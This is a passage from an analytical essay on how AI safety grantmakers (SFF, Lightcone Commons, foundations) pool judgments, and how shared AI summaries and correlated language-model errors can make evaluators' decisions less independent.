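| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| SecureDNA | $1,423,000 | $77,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | $0 | $7,000 | $318,000 | $431,000 |
| Timaeus | $80,000 | $195,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

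Three of the largest grants came almost entirely from one track, and the averager added nothing to them. The averager funded only 31 of the 88 applicants, and nearly half its money went to four of them. One would expect this pattern if averaging favours projects with broad support. The averager gave MIRI nothing, but that doesn't prove that the average recommender disliked it. After the Freedom track had given MIRI $1.6 million, even someone who thought well of MIRI might have preferred to give the next dollar to FAR AI.

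At least two tracks contributed to 55 of the 88 grants, but many of the second contributions were tiny. If we treat the track that gave the most to each applicant as the one that chose it, the other tracks added about $5 million, a sixth of the money the twelve people directed. The same calculation for Manifund's regrantors gave a quarter.

This doesn't show that SFF's recommenders were more independent than Manifund's, because these figures don't measure agreement within a track. The software also reduces overlap between tracks, because once one track has met an applicant's needs, the others' money goes elsewhere. For example, Ana and Ben both liked the lab and the course, but each funded only one.

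The MIRI grant also illustrates the limits of recusal. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, was a recommender in the main track and presumably couldn't fund his own organisation. Recommenders in the Freedom track supplied most of the money. They may simply have admired MIRI's work, and the figures contain no sign that they were doing him a favour.

Tallinn's own preferences mattered as much as the choice of recommenders. SFF had expected to give the Freedom and Fairness tracks $2 million to $4 million each, but $14 million went through the Freedom track and $1.8 million through the Fairness track. Even if the recommenders within each track had equal shares, funding decisions were as concentrated among the twelve recommenders as they would have been among only about nine people directing equal amounts.

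Three applicants, including a Cornell laboratory that works on responsible AI, received funding only from the Fairness track. Its recommenders found projects that the others had passed over, as SFF hopes varied recommenders will. But those three grants totaled about $500,000 out of $34 million. A funder can recruit people with different views but give them little money to distribute, perhaps for good reasons.

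### Two hundred applications in 2026

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) received about 200 proposals for its 2026 round, up from about 120 the year before. It had planned to give away $10 million to $20 million in the main track. Tallinn and Moskovitz ended up putting $63 million into the whole main round, more than $5 million for each of its twelve recommenders.

One of the twelve, Zach Stein-Perlman, published a harsh assessment, *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), before the funders made their decisions. SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, but he found that the required tasks alone took much longer. One task was to spend an hour glancing at 150 to 200 applications and rating his interest in each from 0 to 4, which left about 20 seconds per application. He thinks he didn't read any of them in full. Recommenders often relied on AI summaries instead.

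He also thought the software was full of bugs and several recommenders were poor choices. Many had never made grants before and had little training. They lacked information that professional grantmakers had about the same organisations, and nobody was responsible for following an applicant from one year to the next. Applicants had to fill in a very long form and wait five months for a decision. He still guessed the grants would achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same money.

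The head of SFC, the organisation that runs SFF's rounds, replied that recommenders had to skim all the proposals but form opinions on only 50, and that they could divide the detailed work among themselves. Speculators, who make SFF's quick grants, had already approved over $8 million in April and May, so some applicants didn't have to wait. The head also argued that a shorter form would attract more careless applications, which would compete for attention with the careful ones, but conceded that the software sometimes fell short and promised to interview recommenders about improvements.

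Another recommender from the round endorsed all of Stein-Perlman's criticisms. Mowshowitz, who was taking part for the fourth time, also thought they were valid, and wrote that the process was breaking down under the number of applications. But he still viewed SFF positively overall. He said the applicants were much better than in 2021, and he would gladly have given his choices far more money than the round had. When money is this scarce, one person's support is enough to get an applicant funded only if that person prefers it to many other good applicants, not just to keeping the money.

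Too little time also makes errors more correlated. Broomell and Budescu's fantasy-baseball experiment suggests that people agree more when they see the same information. Recommenders with an afternoon for each application could call different experts or read different papers. If they have only a few minutes, they will probably all read the application's first paragraph, its summary and any notes a colleague has already written. A misleading first paragraph could then fool all of them.

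### Changing a valuation after an argument

Stein-Perlman noticed that one experienced recommender's curves all reached zero at $1.7 million, which implied that no applicant, however large, could do any good with more than that. After he disagreed, the recommender raised the ceiling for some applicants. Stein-Perlman presents this as fixing a mistake, since he thought the original curves clearly didn't represent the recommender's views. The colleague who endorsed his criticisms suspected they were that recommender and said the ceiling had made more sense in context.

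The recommender may have known all along that some organisations could use $3 million but not realised what the curves implied. In that case, the conversation made the recommender's own judgment count for more, and the group lost no independence. Or the recommender may have believed in the ceiling, for instance because large organisations can raise money elsewhere, and given it up because Stein-Perlman seemed sure, in which case Stein-Perlman's opinion now counts twice. Or Stein-Perlman may have convinced the recommender with a new fact or argument. The recommender would then have learned from him, although both will be wrong if the argument is wrong.

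The recommender's next decisions would help show whether they had understood the objection or were deferring. Someone who understands an objection can apply it to applicants nobody has mentioned and will sometimes reach conclusions the objector doesn't share, while someone who is deferring will tend to end up near the objector's numbers. The recommender raised the ceiling for only some applicants, which fits a case-by-case reconsideration but would also fit copying if those were the applicants Stein-Perlman favoured.

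SFF could investigate this, because its software records every edit. It could compare each recommender's first valuations with their last ones, check whether they moved towards a particular colleague's, and see years later which set had been more accurate. Recommenders could read each other's notes while they worked, so the first valuations wouldn't be perfectly independent, and some may have been placeholders. SFF could get cleaner data by asking for a first set of curves before it lets recommenders see each other's notes.

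Losing independence does more harm here than in a group that averages, as it does under the single-approval rule. If Ana talks Chloe into adopting her valuations, the lab gets $40,000, the course $20,000 and the protest group nothing. That is the same result as when all three recommenders were identical, even though Ben still disagrees with Ana. If the protest group was harmful, the conversation did some good. But if Chloe knew something about it that the others didn't, her knowledge no longer affects where the money goes.

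### Lightcone Commons

Oliver Habryka, the chief executive of Lightcone Infrastructure, was a recommender in the 2021 round and helped develop the S-process software. In July 2026 he launched a platform that opens the method to any donor giving away at least $100,000 a year. As Habryka explains in *Lightcone Commons* (2026), funders rank evaluators, applicants or both in the order they would like to support them. They can read the applications and almost all the evaluations before committing any money.

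If several people want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. For example, if two funders have equal budgets and one would give up to $100,000 while the other would give up to $150,000, they each pay $50,000 towards the first $100,000, and the more enthusiastic funder pays the remaining $50,000. The project receives the $150,000 that the more enthusiastic funder was willing to give, not the average of the two amounts.

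Habryka expected $15 million to $25 million for the first round. His tentative list of funders came to about $24 million, including $15 million from Tallinn and Moskovitz. Tallinn's $10 million depended on others matching it.

He named seven confirmed evaluators at the launch, and the platform had fifteen by November:

- Zvi Mowshowitz
- Yafah Edelman, chief strategy officer at Epoch AI
- Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of MIRI
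- Nate Soares, president of MIRI
- Caleb Parikh, who ran the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund
- Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who writes the blog Aceso Under Glass
- Habryka himself

Several of these people already had influence over AI safety funding. Soares and Mowshowitz had been SFF recommenders in 2025, and Parikh's two funds were also contributing money to the round. Habryka's list of ten people he hoped to recruit included Ajeya Cotra and Daniel Kokotajlo who, along with Yudkowsky, were among the five people whom respondents to the 2022 deference survey named most often. The list also included two of Manifund's regrantors, Richard Ngo and Gavin Leech, and Manifund's list of people it wanted for 2026 included Habryka.

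These people often disagree in public, and a panel that included both Yudkowsky and Cotra would not be unanimous about AI. But an applicant rejected by one system may face the same judges, or people who learned from them, in the next. Habryka's wish list did extend a little further, to the journalist Kelsey Piper and to Ben Hoskin, who runs a hedge fund and has written reviews of AI charities.

Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants by mid-November and published a report on them. As with SFF's grants, readers can't tell from the list alone whether the evaluators judged independently. They would need the ranking each evaluator made before reading anyone else's.

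### Features that widen judgment and features that narrow it

Funders can bring their own evaluators, which is probably the platform's best chance of reaching people outside the usual circle. A donor who trusts a hospital administrator or a retired diplomat can give that person a say in how money is allocated. Other evaluators need an invitation from Habryka, so if most donors bring nobody, his acquaintances will do most of the judging.

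Nobody can veto a grant, and evaluators can recommend organisations that haven't applied. Habryka dropped SFF's usual requirement that an applicant first get a Speculator's support. SFF's recommenders can make exceptions, but the requirement gives a standing group of 30 to 40 Speculators a large influence on which applicants the recommenders consider. Without it, an unfamiliar applicant needs to interest only one evaluator.

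Evaluators don't have to look at every application. Mowshowitz plans to ignore those outside his main areas of interest. Specialists in different subjects will have less information in common than twelve people who skim the same 200 proposals. But an application outside everyone's speciality may not get a serious reading.

Before evaluators see an application, Lightcone's staff give it several ratings of one to five stars. An evaluator short of time will naturally begin with the five-star applications, so one small team's taste may influence all fifteen evaluators. A commenter on the launch post asked whether the staff would in effect be evaluating the applications first. The platform could show the stars only after an evaluator has made a first pass.

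Other evaluators and funders can see each evaluator's rankings by default, although evaluators can keep their written notes private. Sharing invites criticism, but it is safer if evaluators write down their own rankings first, as the participants in Becker's experiment did. The platform allows this but doesn't require it.

Habryka also imported recent applications from Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and grantmaking.ai. By November the Epistemics Fund, which Ought sponsors, was also sending its applicants into the common round. Sharing applications gives each funder a wider choice and saves applicants a lot of work. But funders who used to see different proposals now see the same ones, often with the same notes, so one evaluator's mistaken note can lead several funders to reject the same applicant.

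Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, so someone who directs $2 million earns $40,000. This pays for the careful reading that SFF's recommenders had no time for. But evaluators attract money by persuading funders, and Tallinn and Moskovitz were expected to supply more than 60% of that money. An evaluator who wants to back something both men dislike has a financial reason to rank it low.

The platform's "direct grantors", who can give money away immediately, have a similar incentive. If a grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to that project goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to give more to grantors whose choices the evaluators later rate highly. As at the Future Fund, people can increase their budgets by predicting what others will approve.

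Funders may also concentrate their money on a few famous evaluators. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators should spend about ten hours reading their work and watching their debates. A newly rich engineer with a demanding job might instead choose a name they recognise. If one evaluator directed half the money and the other fourteen divided the rest equally, the fifteen would be equivalent to fewer than four people directing equal amounts, even if their errors were completely independent.

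### The case for foundations

A donor who wants less trouble can give the money to a foundation and let its staff choose the grants. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, which Stein-Perlman wrote before his criticism of SFF, lists the advantages. A foundation can move quickly, make private grants and promise support for later years. It can offer money on the condition that an organisation changes its plans, whereas a recommender can only express a wish, and the organisation doesn't know whether that person will have any influence next year. One staff member can follow each grantee over time, so twelve people don't have to evaluate the same applicant from the beginning.

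Foundations can also create projects that nobody has proposed, by deciding that something should exist, searching for people who could do it and offering to pay them. A commenter who does this work in reproductive genetics cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which helped create the field of molecular biology, as a historical example. The commenter said that each such grant takes at least days, and more often weeks or months. A recommender who serves for three months and then returns to another job can't promise the money. Speculators and regrantors can do some of this, but usually with much smaller budgets.

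SFF disputed part of the comparison. Some recommenders return each year, and the Speculators and paid staff remain in place, so the fund does retain knowledge from year to year. Habryka thinks an S-process could eventually preserve more knowledge than Coefficient Giving does, though he admits this is unproven.

Habryka's main reply is that a donor can find out more from evaluators who compete for the donor's trust, because they have a reason to point out the weaknesses in each other's recommendations. A foundation's staff share a reputation, so they have a reason to present a united front to the person who pays them, which Habryka calls a "mutual reputation protection alliance". Mowshowitz similarly warns new donors that large regranting organisations tend to be cautious and bureaucratic, and to make correlated mistakes.

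Foundation staff may disagree sharply in private, then vote and defend the result together, so their errors could be fairly independent even though the donor sees only one opinion. In an S-process, the donor can read the arguments, but evaluators from a single community may argue about details while sharing the assumption that matters most. Competing for the same donor can even make them more alike. Stein-Perlman points out that recommenders have an incentive to say what the funder wants to hear, and that this incentive is perhaps stronger than it is for foundation staff because the funder is watching more closely.

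The 2026 round provides a little evidence about how freely recommenders speak. A commenter on *SFF is very suboptimal* couldn't recall a grantmaker ever publicly explaining why their foundation was doing a poor job. But another commenter suggested that a private note might have been better because the post would damage SFF's reputation. The recommender who endorsed the criticisms was still withholding their own greatest concern because SFF had suggested waiting until it settled its policy in September.

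Donors can divide their money among several systems. Moskovitz, for example, supports Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons. A foundation can also enter its own staff as evaluators at Lightcone Commons, where people whose reputations aren't tied to the foundation's can criticise the staff's recommendations before the money goes out.

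## Grant evaluators who use the same AI tools

The evaluators at SFF and Lightcone Commons can argue with each other and still make the same mistake if the same software prepared what they read. In 2026, several AI safety funders gave their evaluators AI tools or used such tools themselves to review old grants and plan new ones.

### Where funders used AI in 2026

SFF's recommenders read AI summaries, which Stein-Perlman mentions in *SFF is very suboptimal*. The software also suggested improvements to their notes, based on a checklist of seven features that the most useful notes in earlier rounds had shared. One of the software's developers called the checklist a nudge, not a requirement, and said it was one of five to ten ways SFF had used AI in the round.

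Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators some ready-made tools and a budget for using language models, but lets them build their own methods. That should produce more variety than a single standard tool, unless most evaluators are too busy to change the defaults.

A Manifund staff member asked Claude to rank the programme's past grants in hindsight and thought it did "a pretty good job". The six successes in Manifund's 2026 fundraising appeal were Claude's first five choices and its eighth. This agreement would mean more if the organisers had written down their own list before they saw Claude's. Claude may also have treated later funding as a sign of success, as Manifund does with Timaeus.

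Manifund might build a database of everyone in AI safety and use a model to choose who should apply. The model would then affect which people regrantors notice, much earlier in the process than a summary that affects how they judge an applicant.

### How a tool can align people who never talk

Suppose a research group mentions on page nine of its application that its main experiment has already failed once, and the AI summary leaves this out. Twelve recommenders who read only the summary will all overrate the project. If they had skimmed the application instead, only some would have missed the failure.

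A summary can also mislead through emphasis. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) examined news summaries from 27 models and found that they often contained more framing (selective emphasis and omission) than summaries written by people. Framing was especially common in summaries about science and public health. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) compared people who saw an AI summary above a page of search results with people who saw only the results. The summary added no information, and both groups spent about the same time reading, but it still influenced what people thought.

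Karge's model of people who copy a leader gives a rough idea of the possible effect. Suppose each of 12 recommenders adopts an AI tool's view with probability π and otherwise judges alone, and that the tools and the people are equally accurate. If *s* is the chance that two recommenders use the same tool, and *r* is the error correlation between different tools, then

ρ = π² × [s + (1 − s)r]

The table assumes that each recommender follows a tool half the time and, where there are three tools, picks one at random. The values 0.39 and 0.77 come from studies of real models.

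| Tools the recommenders use | Error correlation between recommenders | Effective number among 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One tool | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Three tools, errors correlated at 0.77 | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| Three tools, errors correlated at 0.39 | 0.15 | 4.6 |
| Three tools, unrelated errors | 0.08 | 6.3 |

Using several tools therefore helps much less if the tools make the same mistakes.

### Nine models from seven families

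The May 2026 paper *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tests how much models' mistakes overlap. Its nine judges were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout from Meta, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

The main tasks were short questions about language. In two datasets, a model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In a third, it chose between two explanations. A hundred people had answered each question, and their most common answer counted as correct.

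The researcher scored each model's answers to 1,000 items as 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then calculated the correlation between these scores for all 36 pairs of models. On the first dataset, the correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.60 and averaged 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. The equivalent number of judges was 2.35 and 2.48 on the other two datasets, and 1.99 on a further test in which the models picked the better of two chatbot answers.

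On the first dataset, all nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

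Mixing model families hardly helped. Models from the same family had a correlation only 0.047 higher than models from different families, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Keeping only the most accurate model from each family cut the panel from nine models to seven and lowered the effective number to 1.93. The smaller panel size alone would have lowered it to about 2.09, and the rest of the drop occurred because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

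Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences on which people also disagreed. But ambiguity can't explain most of the result, because the effective number was still only 2.67 on items where at least 80% of people agreed. The paper estimates that similar panels of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 judges. That estimate treats people as interchangeable, so it would miss any groups who think alike.

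### Better models and a filter for their verdicts

Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors may overlap more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (September 2026) first tested five small, downloadable models, each with two sets of instructions. These ten judges chose the better of two answers. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, which made them worth 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a similar test. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent judges.

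Adding five small models to a panel of six leading ones raised its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok. An evaluator who picks an unusual tool for the sake of variety may get worse advice.

The paper also proposes a method called CorrFilter for deciding which majority verdicts to trust. It gives each verdict a score based on the *k* judges who support it. If those judges' errors have an average correlation ρ, the score is

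√(k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ])

Each verdict's score is the square root of its effective number of supporters. A verdict with eight supporters and a correlation of 0.5 scores 1.3, while one with six supporters and a correlation of 0.1 scores 2, so the verdict with fewer supporters ranks higher. CorrFilter then keeps only the highest-ranked verdicts.

In the paper's controlled comparison, CorrFilter never beat the simpler rule of keeping verdicts supported by at least three quarters of the judges. It did worst when the researchers created errors that mainly affected a group of judges biased by the order of the answers. With a fifth of the reference answers reversed in this way, the verdicts CorrFilter kept were right 75.8% of the time, compared with 79.1% for the simpler rule. A filter that counted only supporters outside the biased group reached 81.4%.

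That test also showed that average correlation can be a misleading warning sign. As the researchers added these errors, the majority became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the implied effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A fund could measure a low average correlation among its evaluators and miss a bias that half of them share. The fund would also struggle to use either filter, since the methods that adapt to a new task need about 100 examples with trusted answers.

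### From models to the people who use them

Both papers measure how models label items with known answers. Nobody seems to have tested how much more alike grantmakers' choices become when they read AI summaries first. Studies of forecasters, startup screeners and doctors come closer.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two sensible forecasters who both give an uncertain event a 50% chance will make the same error. Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after ChatGPT's launch. After allowing for people's forecasts moving towards the truth, he found no clear sign that they had also moved towards the models' answers.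 But the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Metaculus users were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy the models.

The closest parallel to a grant round is a field experiment at MIT Solve, which funds social ventures. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 health proposals. Some worked alone, some saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or reject, and some also saw its written reasons. Across 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with GPT-4's recommendation, especially when it was to reject. An earlier version, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), reports that written reasons made people 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria, and that experts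 were affected as much as others.

AI help improved the screeners' decisions overall. Adding written reasons brought no further improvement and may have led screeners to reject more proposals that were unconventional but promising. This would be harmful under the single-approval rule, because if every regrantor reads the same persuasive case against an unusual project, it could discourage the one regrantor who would have approved it.

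Medical studies have measured agreement between people directly. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* (2025) found that AI help raised agreement among pathologists from 0.62 to 0.74, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (2025) found a rise from 0.52 to 0.74 among radiologists. Much of this could reflect greater accuracy, since doctors who are right more often will also agree more often. The cases where the AI was wrong are more informative, and the results there differ. The majority of radiologists contradicted the AI 86 times and was right 76 times. But in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers followed the AI in at least 70% of the cases where it was wrong.

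A review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. If three such readers voted on a mammogram with a wrong suggestion, and their remaining errors were independent, their majority would be right 43% of the time, slightly less often than a single reader. With a right suggestion, it would be right 92% of the time.

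### When AI help makes errors less alike

The opposite can also happen. In *Tool and Trainer?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) taught medical novices to recognise lung cancer on scans. In the first of two experiments, 336 novices had AI help during training, while diagnosing, in both phases or in neither. The researchers then calculated how well groups of three would do by majority vote, and how far this fell short of how they would have done if their errors had been independent.

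| AI help | One person's accuracy | Majority of three | Shortfall from shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 5.1 points |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 6.4 points |
| While diagnosing only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 2.3 points |
| In both phases | 81.3% | 88.8% | 2.0 points |

Without help, many novices tended to misdiagnose the same scans. The AI was right on 25 of the 30 scans, so it probably corrected many of these shared errors. When it was wrong, novices who had help only while diagnosing disagreed with it about two thirds of the time, so they didn't simply replace their own errors with the AI's.

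Help only in training reduced shared errors much less. When one novice in this group misread a scan, an average of 41 of the other 83 misread it too, compared with 47 in the group without help and 26 in the group with help only while diagnosing. Compared with the votes of novices without help, this group's majority votes also fell slightly further short of the accuracy that independent errors would have allowed.

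However, the novices who had help while diagnosing could still see the whole scan. A recommender who reads a summary instead of the application is much less likely to catch the tool's mistakes.

### Finding people outside the usual circle

AI tools could also make grantmaking more varied by saving time. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that screening its 2,900 applications in 2025 would have taken over 190 hours by hand, and that an AI tool halved the time. Evaluators could use the hours they save to read applications from people they have never heard of. But AI also makes proposals easier to write, so evaluators may need those hours to keep up with more applications.

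The team behind the $1 million round that Manifund hosted hopes AI will help with discovery as well. *We're building grantmaking.ai* says that most opportunities are hidden in insiders' networks, private emails and chat channels. It describes software that would sort applications, gather background on them and find promising projects for each funder. A researcher with no friends among the regrantors could then get the same first look as a regrantor's former student. But software that matches projects to a funder's existing priorities will tend to find more of what that funder already likes.

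*Innovating with Generative AI* (2026) warns that a model trained on a panel's past decisions inherits the panel's biases. It recommends training on real outcomes where they exist. Where they don't, it suggests using AI not to judge an idea but to make the strongest case for it before people score it. A fund could try this on applications that no evaluator has picked.

If a tool is accurate enough, following it could be worth the loss of variety. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), leading models ranked new ventures before their outcomes were known. They put about 79% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60% for the best human judge, and simply combining human and AI rankings didn't improve on the best model. Those rankings could be checked against how the ventures did in the market, but AI safety has no comparable test. Models may also have picked up the field's assumptions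 from its published writing. Spiro found that the models' errors varied by topic in much the same way as people's errors had before ChatGPT, though he could compare only five topics.

SFF or Lightcone Commons could measure how much their own AI tools make evaluators' judgments more alike. For each application, they could randomly choose which evaluators start with the AI summary and which start with the original, and record everyone's private scores before any discussion. If scores were closer together among those who started with the summary, the summary would be having this effect. When a summary had left out something important, such as a failed experiment, the fund could also check how many evaluators in each group had missed it.
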